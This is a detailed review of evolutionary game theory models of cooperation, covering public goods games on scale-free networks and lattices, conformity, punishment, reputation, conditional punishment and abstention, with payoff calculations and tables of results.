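A recent repetition by Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, supports the weaker result for the cost per game. They used 1,000 players with four links on average and 300 runs per setting. On the scale-free network, cooperators died out at r = 2. At r = 3, some runs ended in complete defection and others in high cooperation, and from r = 4 cooperators took over completely. On a ring where everyone had four links, cooperators also needed r = 3. The 2008 paper found that the ring did worse, but this disadvantage largely disappeared when Manfredi and colleagues ran the simulations for longer. They tested only whole-number values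 of r, so a smaller difference could remain. They nevertheless describe the advantage of hubs as especially large under the cost per game, which fits neither these figures nor the 2008 comparison.

Marta Santos (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*, concludes that the act of giving matters more than the amount given. Halliday objects to treating every contribution as equally cooperative. In the example above, the hub earns 3.74 and its neighbours earn 0.14 each, yet each of them contributes 1. People often expect the rich to give more, so they might regard such a hub as a free rider and stop cooperating with it or punish it. The model leaves out both reactions.

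In the 2008 simulations, wealth on scale-free networks was unequal even when everybody cooperated. It followed a power law, with a few very rich players and many poor ones, whereas cooperators on a regular network all ended up with about the same wealth.

### Hubs that follow the majority

Hubs lead their neighbours in these models because players look only at payoffs. Manfredi and colleagues added conformity, the tendency to do what most people nearby are doing. The probability that a player copied a neighbour depended partly on payoffs and partly on conformity, with each player giving some weight to payoffs and the rest to conformity. The conformity part was the share of the player's neighbourhood, including the player, that already used the neighbour's strategy.

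A cooperating hub with ten links, four of them to poorer defectors, would never copy a defector if it looked only at payoffs. If it weighs payoffs and conformity equally, it picks a defector 40 percent of the time and copies that defector with probability 0.5 × 4/11. It therefore has about a 7 percent chance of defecting in each round, and if it does, many of its neighbours will defect too.

With weights spread evenly over the population, cooperation on the scale-free network was well below its previous level at r = 3 and matched it only at r = 5. Every run with conformity ended in either full cooperation or full defection. When most players were strong conformists, about half the runs ended in full cooperation for any r from 3 to 5, so the reward for cooperating hardly mattered. Some runs ended in full cooperation at r = 2 or below, where cooperators had always died out before.

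Conformity had the opposite effect on the ring. Without it, a few isolated defectors always survived at high r because they earned more than the cooperators around them. Conformity made them switch, and cooperators took over completely from r = 4. So conformity helps clusters on a ring, but the advantage of hubs depends on well-connected players ignoring what most of their neighbours do.

### Networks outside the models

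People differ widely in how many contacts they have, but their networks only partly match the basic scale-free model. Masuda notes that not all social networks are scale-free, and Halliday places real life somewhere between scale-free and regular networks. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* adds that real contact networks have many triangles, which helped cooperation up to T = 2 in simulations by Assenza and colleagues.

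Groups in real networks also differ from those in the models. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues studied scientists who write papers together. Each paper is a joint project, and some authors may leave the work to others. Researchers often record such data as a network in which any two co-authors share a link. A scientist who has written several papers with different people becomes a hub, and the usual rule puts the hub and all the co-authors into one large group, although they may never all have worked together.

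When Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues used the actual groups of coauthors instead of groups formed by the usual rule, cooperation rose. They also found that larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain. The usual rule gives hubs the largest groups, so it probably understates cooperation on networks of this kind.

Scientific collaboration also shows why it is hard to choose between the cost schemes. If researchers divide a fixed number of working hours among their projects, the situation resembles the cost per player, which favours cooperating hubs. If every project needs the same amount of work from each author, the cost per game fits better, and hubs help much less. All the models assume that people copy neighbours who earn more, which experiments with people have tested directly.

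## Punishment and reputation in groups of three: the model of Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund

Clusters and hubs help cooperators by raising their earnings. Punishment lowers defectors' earnings, but in a well-mixed population second-order free riders gradually displace punishers. *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games* (Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, 2003) examined whether punishers fare better when everyone has fixed neighbours.

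In the model of Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, each player has six neighbours, as on a triangular lattice. A player forms a group of three with any two neighbours who are also linked to each other, so everyone belongs to six groups and plays six public goods games per round. A cooperator contributes 1 to each game. After each game, every punisher fines every defector in it. Each fine reduces the defector's payoff by β = 1.5 and the punisher's by γ = 1, and these amounts are not divided by the group size. A defector surrounded by punishers therefore receives two fines in each of its six games and loses 18 in total.

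Players add up their payoffs from the six games and then all update at once. Each compares its total with that of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

Players can cooperate or defect, and they can punish defectors or not, which gives four strategies. Defectors who punish other defectors disappear quickly because they do badly when grouped together. In a group of three, each pays to fine the other two and is fined by both, losing 5.

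### Thresholds with and without punishment

Cooperators in groups of three need r above 3 when there is no lattice or punishment. Brandt and colleagues found much lower thresholds on the lattice.

| | Lowest r at which cooperators survive | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 2.07 | Cooperators and defectors coexist up to about 2.48, then cooperators take over |
| Punishment | 1.35 | Either defectors or cooperators take over, depending on the starting arrangement |
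| Punishment and reputation | 1.25 | Punishing cooperators dominate for most r |

Punishment lowers the threshold and also ends the coexistence of cooperators and defectors. Two neighbours share two groups, so at r = 2.2 a defector gains 1.47 from each neighbour who cooperates. Without punishment, defectors earn most when cooperators surround them, which lets small groups of defectors persist. If the neighbour also punishes, its two fines turn the gain into a loss of 1.53, and defectors earn least when punishers surround them. Punishers lose 2 for every defecting neighbour, so they do worst when defectors surround them. Whichever type is more common in an area therefore tends to spread there.

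The outcome above r = 1.35 therefore depends on the initial number and positions of each type of player. Just above the threshold, according to Hauert, defectors usually seem to be winning until the cooperators and punishers catch up. Most punishers in a random start are probably too scattered to survive, so the recovery happens only once the few compact groups have grown. On a small lattice, chance can decide the result.

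### Why a border of punishers holds

Suppose punishing cooperators fill one half of the lattice and defectors fill the other, with a straight border between them. A punisher on the border has four cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones. Three of its groups contain only cooperators, two contain one defector, and one contains two defectors. These three kinds of group receive totals of 9, 4 and 1 contributions, which add up to 14, so the punisher's share is 14r/3. It pays 6 to contribute and 4 to fine defectors.

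The defector opposite has two cooperating neighbours. One of its groups contains both of them, two contain one of them, and the other three contain only defectors. It receives 4r/3 and is fined 1.5 four times.

| Player on the border | Share of the pots | Contributions | Fines, paid or imposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing cooperator | 14r/3 | −6 | −4 | 14r/3 − 10 |
| Defector facing punishers | 4r/3 | 0 | −6 | 4r/3 − 6 |
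| Ordinary cooperator | 14r/3 | −6 | 0 | 14r/3 − 6 |
| Defector facing ordinary cooperators | 4r/3 | 0 | 0 | 4r/3 |

The punisher earns more than the defector if 10r/3 is above 4, which means r above 1.2. An ordinary cooperator earns more than the defector only if r is above 1.8. At r = 1.5, a border of ordinary cooperators loses because they earn 1 and the defectors earn 2. A border of punishers holds, although both sides earn much less, with punishers at −3 and defectors at −4. Players copy whoever does better nearby, so punishment works as long as it lowers defectors' payoffs more than punishers' payoffs.

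For other fines and costs, the border holds if

r > 1.8 − 1.2(β − γ).

Only the difference between the fine and its cost matters here, because a border punisher bears the cost of four fines and the defector opposite receives the same number.

As on the square lattice, the simulated thresholds, here 1.35 and 2.07, are higher because the borders that form in simulations are ragged. Suppose the punishers have half filled another row along the border. The last punisher in that row has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 4r − 12, or −6.8 at r = 1.3. Its three defecting neighbours earn −6.4, −4.3 and −2.1, so it may copy any of them, which would shorten the row. The defector next in the row touches three punishers and earns −6.4. The two punishers below it earn −1.1 and −3.9, so it may copy one of them, which would lengthen the row.

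The chance of each change is proportional to the sum of the payoff differences. This sum is 18 − 8r for the last punisher and 6r for the defector beside it. The row therefore grows on average only if r is above 18/14, or about 1.29, which is closer to the simulated 1.35 than to 1.2. Without punishment, the same calculation gives 2.25, which is between 2.07, where cooperators begin to survive, and 2.48, where they take over. A single step is the mildest kind of irregularity. A punisher at the tip of a compact block also has three defecting neighbours, but it has less support because the defectors around the tip touch only one or two punishers and incur few fines.

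### The frozen mixture

Once the defectors are gone, punishers have no one to fine, so they earn the same as ordinary cooperators, 6r − 6. Players copy only neighbours who earned more, so nobody changes strategy again and the lattice stays divided into patches of the two types.

The number of punishers that remain depends on what happened while there were still defectors. On a straight border with defectors, an ordinary cooperator earns 4 more than a punisher, so punishers there tend to switch to ordinary cooperation. When r is low, defectors break through borders held by ordinary cooperators, who last only where punishers shield them. When r is high, ordinary cooperators can drive out defectors without help and keep the money that punishers spend on punishment. The share of punishers in the final mixture therefore falls as r rises, and ordinary cooperators can make up almost 80 percent of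 the population.

Everyone in such a population cooperates, but most members would not punish a defector. Cooperation lasts because players only copy one another, so defectors cannot reappear once they have died out. If a player in a large patch of ordinary cooperators defected by mistake at r = 1.5, it would earn 6 while its neighbours earned 2, and defection would spread through the patch until it reached punishers.

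The patches freeze because of the copying rule. Under the Fermi rule, a player copies a neighbour with the same payoff half of the time, so the patches would keep shifting at random. Using the Fermi rule, Helbing and colleagues later found that ordinary cooperators can disappear even without reputation.

### How reputation favours punishers

Brandt and colleagues then let players occasionally learn whether their co-players punish. If neither co-player is a punisher, a cooperator learns this with probability 0.1 and defects in that game because nobody will fine it. Punishing cooperators do the same. This small amount of opportunism breaks the tie between punishers and ordinary cooperators.

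With r = 1.5 and no permanent defectors on the lattice, three cooperators who all contribute earn 0.5 each. If all three are ordinary cooperators, each defects one time in ten, and the average payoff drops to 0.45. If one of the three is a punisher, the other two always contribute because they face a punisher. The punisher still defects one time in ten because neither co-player punishes, so it earns 0.55 on average and the other two earn 0.45 each. In groups with two or three punishers, everybody contributes and earns 0.5.

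On a straight border between the two types, a punisher therefore earns 3.05 over its six games and an ordinary cooperator earns 2.75, so ordinary cooperators copy punishers. As punishers spread, the chances to defect without being punished disappear, and eventually everyone contributes all the time. Brandt and colleagues note the irony that making individuals less cooperative makes the society more cooperative.

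Reputation also lowers the threshold from 1.35 to 1.25. Hauert attributes this to cooperators becoming harder to exploit. A punisher in a group with two defectors sometimes keeps its contribution, which saves it money and denies the defectors a share. On a straight border, this lowers the r that punishers need to avoid losing ground from 1.2 to about 1.16. This drop is smaller than in the simulations, where reputation also removes ordinary cooperators from places that defectors could otherwise enter.

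The model assumes that any information players get about their co-players is free and correct, so nobody can pretend to be a punisher. If ordinary cooperators could gain a punisher's reputation without ever paying to fine anyone, they would share its protection, and the tie would return.

### Fines that leave everyone worse off

Sasaki and Uchida (2026) note in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* that punishment is usually regarded as wasteful because its costs offset its benefits. In the lattice model, this waste is temporary because punishers bear these costs only while defectors remain.

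Large fines can cause a more lasting loss. When r is below 1, each unit contributed returns less than one unit to the whole group, so contributing destroys wealth. Hauert warns that punishers can enforce even this perverted kind of cooperation. With γ = 1, a straight border of punishers holds at r below 1 once β is above 1.67. For example, if β = 2 and r = 0.8, a punisher on the border earns −6.3 and the defector opposite earns −6.9.

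If punishers take over the lattice under these conditions, each loses 1.2 per round, whereas a population of defectors would earn zero. No punisher can avoid this loss by defecting alone, because a single defector among punishers would lose 20.8. Since players imitate better-off neighbours whether or not contributions are useful, fines can enforce harmful contributions as well as useful ones. With the values that Brandt and colleagues chose, the thresholds stay above 1 and the problem does not arise.

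### The same game without a lattice

In a well-mixed population, cooperation breaks down because punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same payoff when everyone cooperates. In *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) studied large populations whose members meet in random pairs. Each player can send the other a gift at a cost c to itself, and can then impose a fine β on a partner who sent nothing. Among cooperators, a rare defector saves c and on average loses β times the share of punishers. Defectors therefore cannot spread while the share of punishers is above c/β, which is two-thirds for c = 1 and β = 1.5.

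Nothing keeps the share of punishers that high. When there are no defectors, punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same, and their shares drift at random. When a few defectors appear by accident, punishers pay to fine them and ordinary cooperators don't, so the share of punishers falls slightly each time. Sooner or later it falls below c/β. The next defectors to appear then spread until no cooperators or punishers remain.

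Hauert reports the same result for groups of ten. Cooperation can last longer there because a defector faces more potential punishers, so a smaller share of them is enough to deter it, but cooperation still breaks down eventually.

Sigmund and colleagues found that reputation prevents this collapse. If cooperators sometimes recognise a non-punisher and withhold the gift, punishers earn more than ordinary cooperators, and the drift becomes a steady movement towards punishment. Any chance of being recognised, however small, is enough. The population then has two stable states, one in which everybody cooperates and punishes and one in which nobody does either. They also considered defectors who recognise a punisher and cooperate to avoid the fine, but this mattered less.

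However, reputation does not help punishers get started. When punishers compete directly with defectors and reputation is weak, they need a share of more than (c + γ)/(β + γ) to win. For c = γ = 1 and β = 1.5, that is 80 percent. Punishers win from equal shares only if 2c < β − γ, but with these values 2c is 2 and β − γ is only 0.5.

Group size explains part of the difference from the lattice results, since a defector in a group of three can receive two fines per game. By the same reasoning, the required share of punishers in groups of three at r = 1.5 is one-half. In a well-mixed population, punishers cannot reach that share if they begin as a small minority. On a lattice, they need a majority only in their own neighbourhood, and a large enough compact group can expand from there.

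### Leaving the game

Punishers can also persist in a well-mixed population if players have the option to sit the game out for a small fixed income. Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006), in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, found that an infinitely large population with this option either settles into a mixture of punishing and ordinary cooperators or oscillates forever between cooperators, defectors and abstainers, without any punishers.

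When defectors are common, playing yields a lower payoff than staying out, so abstainers spread. The few who still play then often meet in groups smaller than r, where a contribution returns more than its own value to the contributor. Cooperators now do better than abstainers and spread, groups grow, and defectors spread again, completing the oscillation.

In a finite population, chance can lead out of this cycle. When most players abstain, groups are small and contain few defectors, so punishing lowers a player's payoff only slightly and punishers can take over. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) is the published version of the preprint in which punishers dominated more than 80 percent of the time, and uses a lower fine and a lower cost of punishing. It calculates how long a population of 100 would spend in each state if random switches of strategy were very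 rare.

| Share of time dominated by | Players may abstain | Everyone must play |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing cooperators | 72% | 0% |
| Ordinary cooperators | 14% | 0% |
| Abstainers | 9% | not available |
| Defectors | 5% | 100% |

The option to abstain does not remove the payoff tie between punishers and ordinary cooperators. Ordinary cooperators still sometimes replace punishers by drift, and defectors follow, but abstainers allow punishers to return. This return is harder when punishers also fine abstainers, and in that version of the model punishers dominated only 40 percent of the time. Fining ordinary cooperators for failing to punish made little difference, because punishers, ordinary cooperators and defectors were rarely present together, and without a defector in the group nobody can tell who would have punished.

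This route is unavailable where nobody can opt out, as in Hauert and colleagues' example of preserving the climate. The lattice model works without an opt-out, but it requires that people interact with and copy only their neighbours.

### Fines as spite

Mayuko Nakamaru and Yoh Iwasa, who published lattice models of punishment in 2005 and 2006, compared two ways payoffs can affect which strategies spread. In the viability version, a low payoff shortens a player's life. In the fertility version, it reduces the player's chance of reproducing. A punisher might benefit more directly in the viability version, because a fined neighbour is more likely to die and leave a place that the punisher's strategy can fill. In the fertility version, the fine helps only when the two compete for a place left empty for other reasons.

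In *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, Nakamaru reports that defectors who punish other defectors help cooperators to evolve in a well-mixed population in the viability version of the model, but not in the fertility version. On a lattice, they help punishing cooperators to spread in both versions, while ordinary cooperators hold them back. Nakamaru concludes that punishment is a form of spite, in which a player lowers its own payoff to harm another, and that the advantage of spite depends on the model.

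Brandt and colleagues found no such role for punishing defectors, which vanished early in their simulations. Under their imitation rule, a player whose payoff drops becomes more likely to give up its strategy, as in the viability version. A high payoff also spreads a strategy faster, as in the fertility version, but punishing defectors rarely earn high payoffs.

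## How punishing cooperators displace cooperators who do not punish

In the lattice model of Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, punishers needed a reputation to displace ordinary cooperators. Without one, the two types coexisted in frozen patches. In 2010 Dirk Helbing, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and György Szabó published simulations in which punishers completely replaced ordinary cooperators even without a reputation. In any position, an ordinary cooperator still earns at least as much as a punisher would. Punishers win because the two types end up in separate places, where each must compete with defectors on its own.

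### What punishing is worth at a border

In the model of Helbing and colleagues, players occupy a square lattice, and each has four neighbours and belongs to five groups of five. Suppose the other four members of a group include N_C ordinary cooperators, N_P punishing cooperators and N_D defectors. A player's payoff from that group depends on the player's strategy as follows.

| Strategy | Payoff from one group |
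|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperator | r(N_C + N_P + 1)/5 − 1 |
| Punishing cooperator | r(N_C + N_P + 1)/5 − 1 − γN_D/4 |
| Defector | r(N_C + N_P)/5 − βN_P/4 |

Players add up their five payoffs and update one at a time by the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. The model also contains defectors who punish other defectors, but they usually die out early and the formulas omit them.

Suppose punishers fill one half of the lattice and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A punisher on the border and the defector opposite each meet the other type seven times over their five groups. The punisher loses 7γ/4 to the cost of punishing, and the defector loses 7β/4 in fines. If the fine equals its cost, punishing does not change the payoff gap across a straight border.

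Punishment does narrow the payoff gap where the border is irregular. A lone defector among punishers meets four of them in each of its five groups and loses 5β. Each neighbour shares only two groups with it and loses γ/2 by punishing it. With r = 4.4 and β = γ = 0.1, the defector earns 17.1 among punishers and 17.6 among ordinary cooperators, while its neighbours earn 15.2 in both cases. A neighbour that compares itself with the defector will almost certainly copy it in either case. But when the defector makes the comparison, it returns to cooperation 2.1 percent of the time among punishers and 0.9 percent of the time among ordinary cooperators.

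The advantage reverses for a lone punisher among defectors, who loses 5γ and lowers each neighbour's payoff by only β/2. When β = γ, punishing therefore helps players with punishers around them and harms those without.

### From a random mixture to a majority of punishers

Helbing and colleagues followed one run with these values on a lattice of 10,000 players.

| Step | State of the lattice |
|---|---|
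| 0 | All four strategies equally common and mixed at random |
| 10 | Defectors in the majority |
| 100 | Ordinary cooperators in the lead, punishing defectors almost gone |
| 500 | Punishers and ordinary cooperators in separate areas, with defectors between them |
| 1,000 | Both types still competing with defectors on separate fronts |
| 2,000 | No ordinary cooperators, a large majority of punishers and a few defectors |

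When strategies start out randomly mixed, defectors spread first because nearly all of them have cooperators to exploit. A few clusters of cooperators survive, and many contain both punishers and cooperators who do not punish. Inside a cluster there are no defectors to fine, so the two types earn the same and copy each other at random. Because the clusters are small, one type soon disappears from each by chance.

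Helbing and colleagues show this sorting in more detail in *Punish, but not too hard*, for r = 3.8, γ = 0.2 and β = 0.3. At step 10 the islands still contained both punishers and ordinary cooperators. By step 40 the two types had largely separated, and by step 150 punishers had replaced most of the ordinary cooperators.

Each island of punishers or ordinary cooperators then grows or shrinks according to how well it does against the defectors around it. At r = 4.4, ordinary cooperators could coexist with defectors indefinitely if there were no punishers, gaining ground in some places and losing it in others. Punishers lose ground to defectors slightly less often. Defectors can therefore take an area from ordinary cooperators and then lose it to punishers, but areas seldom pass from punishers to ordinary cooperators in this way. The ordinary cooperators die out even though punishers hardly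 ever replace them directly. Szolnoki and Perc later called this indirect territorial competition.

The process depends on defectors, which separate the two cooperative types and so keep ordinary cooperators from getting much benefit from the fines that punishers impose. The length of the simulation also matters, because at step 100 of this run ordinary cooperators appeared to be winning.

### When defectors die out first

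When the fine is high relative to the cost of punishing, defectors disappear while some cooperators who do not punish remain. Under the Fermi rule, patches of the two types of cooperator then keep shifting at random, as in the voter model, where each player adopts the state of a random neighbour.

Patches merge very slowly under this rule. The number of links between unlike players falls roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of time, so it only halves between step 1,000 and step 1 million. Helbing and colleagues needed up to 10 million steps on a lattice of 160,000 players. They report that punishers win because they are in the majority by the time the defectors disappear. In the voter model, a type's chance of taking over equals its share of the population, so punishers are likely but not certain to win.

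Punishers displace ordinary cooperators much faster when a few new defectors keep appearing. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) started with 60 percent punishers and 40 percent ordinary cooperators on a lattice of 2.56 million players. They set the multiplication factor r too low for ordinary cooperators to survive beside defectors. Without mutations, the shares hardly moved. In other runs, players switched to a random strategy with a probability of one in a million per update, or about two or three players in the whole population at each step.

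Defectors that appeared among ordinary cooperators spread through their patches, and punishers then took over those areas. The share of defectors rose temporarily, then fell as punishers spread. The final outcome was the same as without mutations, but the population reached it far sooner.

Frequent mutations have the opposite effect because they scatter defectors inside the punishers' clusters. With r = 3.5 and β = γ = 0.6, punishers dominated up to a mutation rate of about one in 1,000. At around one in 100, defectors took over almost completely. Punishers can withstand a higher mutation rate when the fine is higher.

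The update rule explains most of the contrast with Brandt and colleagues' frozen mixture, which would persist however long the simulation ran. Under the Fermi rule, the mixture eventually disappears, but the two types would also seem to coexist unless the simulation ran for a very long time.

The size of the fines probably matters too. A defector surrounded by punishers lost 18 per round in Brandt and colleagues' model but 0.5 in the run described above. Heavy fines remove defectors quickly and end the territorial competition before it has eliminated the ordinary cooperators. With light fines, some defectors survive and the competition continues until the ordinary cooperators are gone.

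### How the outcome depends on the fine and its cost

In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues mapped the outcomes for cooperators, defectors and punishing cooperators at r = 3.8 and K = 0.5. When the fine is small, punishers die out and the other two types coexist on the lattice. At a critical fine, punishers abruptly replace the ordinary cooperators. As the fine rises further, the share of defectors shrinks smoothly, and at a punishment cost of 0.1 it reaches zero at a fine of about 0.326.

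The first change is abrupt because a mixture of defectors and ordinary cooperators competes with a mixture of defectors and punishers, and each is stable on its own. The mixture that gains ground on the other takes over the whole lattice, and the advantage switches between them at the critical fine. The second change is gradual because only defectors and punishers remain.

When the cost of punishing is above about 0.65, defectors and punishers no longer coexist, and a high enough fine takes the population straight from defectors and ordinary cooperators to punishers alone. Helbing and colleagues found that a high enough fine leaves only punishers, whatever the cost. The "not too hard" in their title refers to a separate model, in which defectors punish. In the model where cooperators punish, a higher fine never reduced cooperation.

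The pattern changes with r, as the results from the three 2010 papers show.

| r | Small fine | Intermediate fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Defectors only | No mixture | Punishers only |
| 3.5 | Defectors only | Defectors and punishers, if the cost is below about 0.51 | Punishers only |
| 3.8 | Defectors and ordinary cooperators | Defectors and punishers, if the cost is below about 0.65 | Punishers only |
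| 4.4 | Defectors and ordinary cooperators | Defectors and punishers, if the cost is moderate | Punishers only |

Defectors and punishers can coexist over a range of fines because the shape of the clusters adjusts. A higher fine favours punishers at a border of a given shape, but it also changes the typical size and curvature of the clusters. This changes how many punishers and defectors each border player has as neighbours, which partly offsets the change in payoffs.

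### Punishers who adjust their fines

A punisher surrounded by defectors bears a high cost and achieves little. Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, therefore added conditional punishers, whose fines depend on how many punishers the group contains. A conditional punisher imposes a quarter of the normal fine when it is the only punisher in the group, half when there are two, and the full fine when there are four. Its cost changes in proportion to the fine.

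On a straight border with defectors, conditional punishers bear a punishment cost of γ, 43 percent less than the 1.75γ that unconditional punishers bear. The defectors opposite them lose 1.19β in fines instead of 1.75β, a reduction of 32 percent. Conditional punishers therefore do better than unconditional punishers on such a border if the cost γ is more than three-quarters of the fine β.

The simulations agree with this in broad terms. At r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.3, raising the fine took the population through four states:

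1. defectors with ordinary cooperators
2. defectors with conditional punishers
3. defectors with unconditional punishers
4. unconditional punishers only

Ordinary cooperators disappeared at a lower fine than in the game without conditional punishers. Above a cost of about 0.56, unconditional punishers could not survive at any fine, and conditional punishers were eventually the only strategy left on the lattice.

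The two types of punisher never coexisted for long while defectors remained. They sorted into separate areas and competed indirectly, through the defectors, just as punishers and ordinary cooperators do, and one abruptly replaced the other at a critical fine. By contrast, at r = 3.5 the first punishers to survive appeared gradually as the fine rose. Ordinary cooperators cannot survive at this r, so the punishers had none to displace.

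In one run at r = 3.5, with a fine of 0.58 and a cost of 0.9, Szolnoki and Perc placed a block of unconditional punishers and a block of conditional punishers among defectors. The unconditional punishers kept defectors out, but their block shrank steadily and vanished. The conditional punishers spread even though narrow lines of defectors entered their block. Szolnoki and Perc explain that if these defectors spread further, they ruin the groups they depend on and earn little, so their neighbours stop copying them.

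Conditional punishment produced more cooperation per unit spent on punishing, except where the cost of punishing was very low. At higher fines, however, unconditional punishers reached a higher overall level of cooperation.

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tested punishers who double both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half of the members cooperate. They competed with punishers who always impose the same fine, cooperators who do not punish, and defectors. In a reversed version, punishers doubled the fine and its cost in groups where fewer than half cooperated. Doubling in the more cooperative groups eliminated defectors at fines 10 to 20 percent lower than in the reversed version.

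The straight border again suggests why. Doubling punishment in cooperative groups lowers a border punisher's payoff by an extra 3γ and the opposing defector's by an extra 4β. Fines in this model are not divided by four. In the reversed version, the punisher loses an extra 4γ and the defector an extra 3β.

Lee and colleagues present the result as a saving of about 15 percent over uniform punishment, but this applies only to the basic fine. The comparison with uniform punishers is also indirect, although they won most of the reversed games in which punishers survived. A border defector loses 11β to punishers who double and 7β to uniform ones, so even with a basic fine 15 percent lower, its total loss is about a third higher.

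The simulations by Helbing and colleagues also depended on the starting arrangement. On lattices of 1.44 million players, populations that began as uniform blocks had not settled into the same mixture as randomly mixed ones after 100,000 steps. The researchers had expected this difference to disappear on a large lattice after enough time, but near some borders of their map they needed up to 100 times as many steps.

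Fines can also depend on how much the offender contributed. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, let 2,500 players contribute any amount between 0 and 1 and fine those who gave less than a threshold. Contributions, thresholds and the severity of fines started at zero and changed by mutation. Players with low payoffs were more likely to die, and a random neighbour's offspring replaced them. On a lattice, contributions rose most when punishers fined everyone below the threshold about equally. When partners were random, a fine that shrank as the contribution grew worked better.

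These results are compatible with those of Szolnoki and Perc, whose punishers go easier on defectors when few others support punishment. The strict punishers in Shimao and Nakamaru's model punish someone who contributes almost enough as harshly as someone who contributes far less. In that model, fines were ten times as high as the cost of imposing them, so punishers had much less reason to economise.

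### Punishing those who defect against one's neighbours

Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, varied which defectors punishers fined. Players had eight neighbours and played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Under direct punishment, punishers fined defectors among their own neighbours. Under indirect punishment, they fined defectors among the 16 players two steps away. These defectors may exploit the punisher's neighbours but never play against the punisher.

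With T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, no players cooperated without punishment. At a fine of 0.2, indirect punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment when the cost of punishing was below 0.04, and full cooperation when it was below 0.02. But under indirect punishment cooperation disappeared above a cost of 0.1, compared with 0.15 under direct punishment. In a milder game with T = 1.05 and S = −0.05, where 56 percent of players cooperated without punishment, indirect punishment again did better only in a narrow range of low fines and costs.

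Counting the fines at the edge of a cluster helps to explain why the range is narrow.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Long straight border: fines on a border defector | 3 | 7 |
| Long straight border: fines a border punisher pays for | 3 | 7 |
| 3 by 3 block of punishers: fines on the defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3 |
| 3 by 3 block of punishers: fines the middle player on that side pays for | 3 | 13 |

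On a long border, indirect punishment more than doubles the fines on the defectors who matter most. Around a small block of punishers, it mostly fines defectors farther away, while the punishers' costs rise steeply. With T = 1.2, a fine of 0.2 and a cost of 0.11, the middle player on a side of the block earns 4.1 under direct punishment and 3.0 under indirect punishment, while the defector facing it earns 3.0 either way. Small groups of punishers can therefore survive only if they punish directly, unless imposing fines costs them very little.

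Raising the fine did not reliably help indirect punishers. At a cost of 0.03, cooperation appeared at a fine of about 0.1, slightly below the fine needed under direct punishment. As the fine rose further, ordinary cooperators replaced the punishers and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation returned only above 0.58, and defectors disappeared at 0.66, compared with 0.26 under direct punishment.

The likely reason is that indirect punishers weaken defectors who compete with the punishers' neighbours, some of whom are ordinary cooperators. These cooperators are then protected without punishing anyone themselves, which removes part of the advantage punishers gain from living apart from them.

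### Larger groups and random networks

The explanation requires only that players have a limited set of partners and copy them, so it should also apply beyond the four-neighbour lattice. Helbing and colleagues found that punishers could also drive out ordinary cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. They expect defectors to win when everybody interacts with everybody else, but their simulations do not show how large groups can become before that happens.

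This limit matters for their illustration, in which punishers are countries that meet the emission targets of the Kyoto climate treaty and pressure those that do not. Countries affect the global climate, and many trade with most of the others, so their situation is closer to the well-mixed case, in which the punishers lose.

Helbing and colleagues also rewired each link of a 160,000-player lattice with probability 0.99, leaving every player with four links. At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.05, this nearly random regular graph gave results similar to the lattice's as the fine increased. Punishers therefore do not need the lattice's regular geometry, in which a player's neighbours share other neighbours.

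The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of triangles, because the four-neighbour lattice has none and the random graph has hardly any. Punishers also won on lattices with triangles, including the one with groups of nine, but Helbing and colleagues did not vary the number of triangles while keeping everything else the same.

### Punishers on scale-free networks

Helbing and colleagues expected free-riding to fall even further when players differ in their number of links, since hubs help cooperators in games without punishment. Later simulations with punishment do not support this. *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs* (Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2013) used scale-free networks of 1,000 players with four links on average. Players met in pairs, and in the main version every cooperator punished. This is equivalent to a game without punishment in which a defector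 gets T − β from a cooperator and the cooperator gets S − γ.

Vukov and colleagues varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 0, which also covers games milder than the prisoner's dilemma. Without punishment, cooperators won more than half of the runs in 49 percent of this range, compared with 25 percent in a well-mixed population. Punishment enlarged this share only when it cost less than about 54 percent of the fine. Below 31 percent, punishment helped at every T and S. Between 77 and 100 percent, cooperation did worse than without punishment.

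Hubs bear the highest cost of punishing. A punishing hub with 50 defecting neighbours loses 50γ, while a defector whose only link is to that hub loses β once. Like the charge per link in Masuda's model, punishing reduces the high payoffs that make others copy a cooperating hub. On the square lattice, where everyone has the same number of links, punishers took over at r = 3.5 with a fine equal to its cost (β = γ = 0.6). The games differ, so the two cost limits are only roughly comparable. Under weak selection, Vukov and colleagues report that any fine above its cost helps on scale-free networks too.

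Evidence on whether punishers displace ordinary cooperators on these networks is limited. Vukov and colleagues devote one paragraph to simulations with all three strategies. Every run ended with a single strategy, and punishers and ordinary cooperators each won about half of the runs in which cooperation prevailed. The winner depended mainly on which strategy the hubs had at the start.

*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (2022) also argues in its discussion that, on a scale-free one-dimensional lattice, the type held by the player with the most links has the advantage, so punishers and ordinary cooperators should win about equally often.

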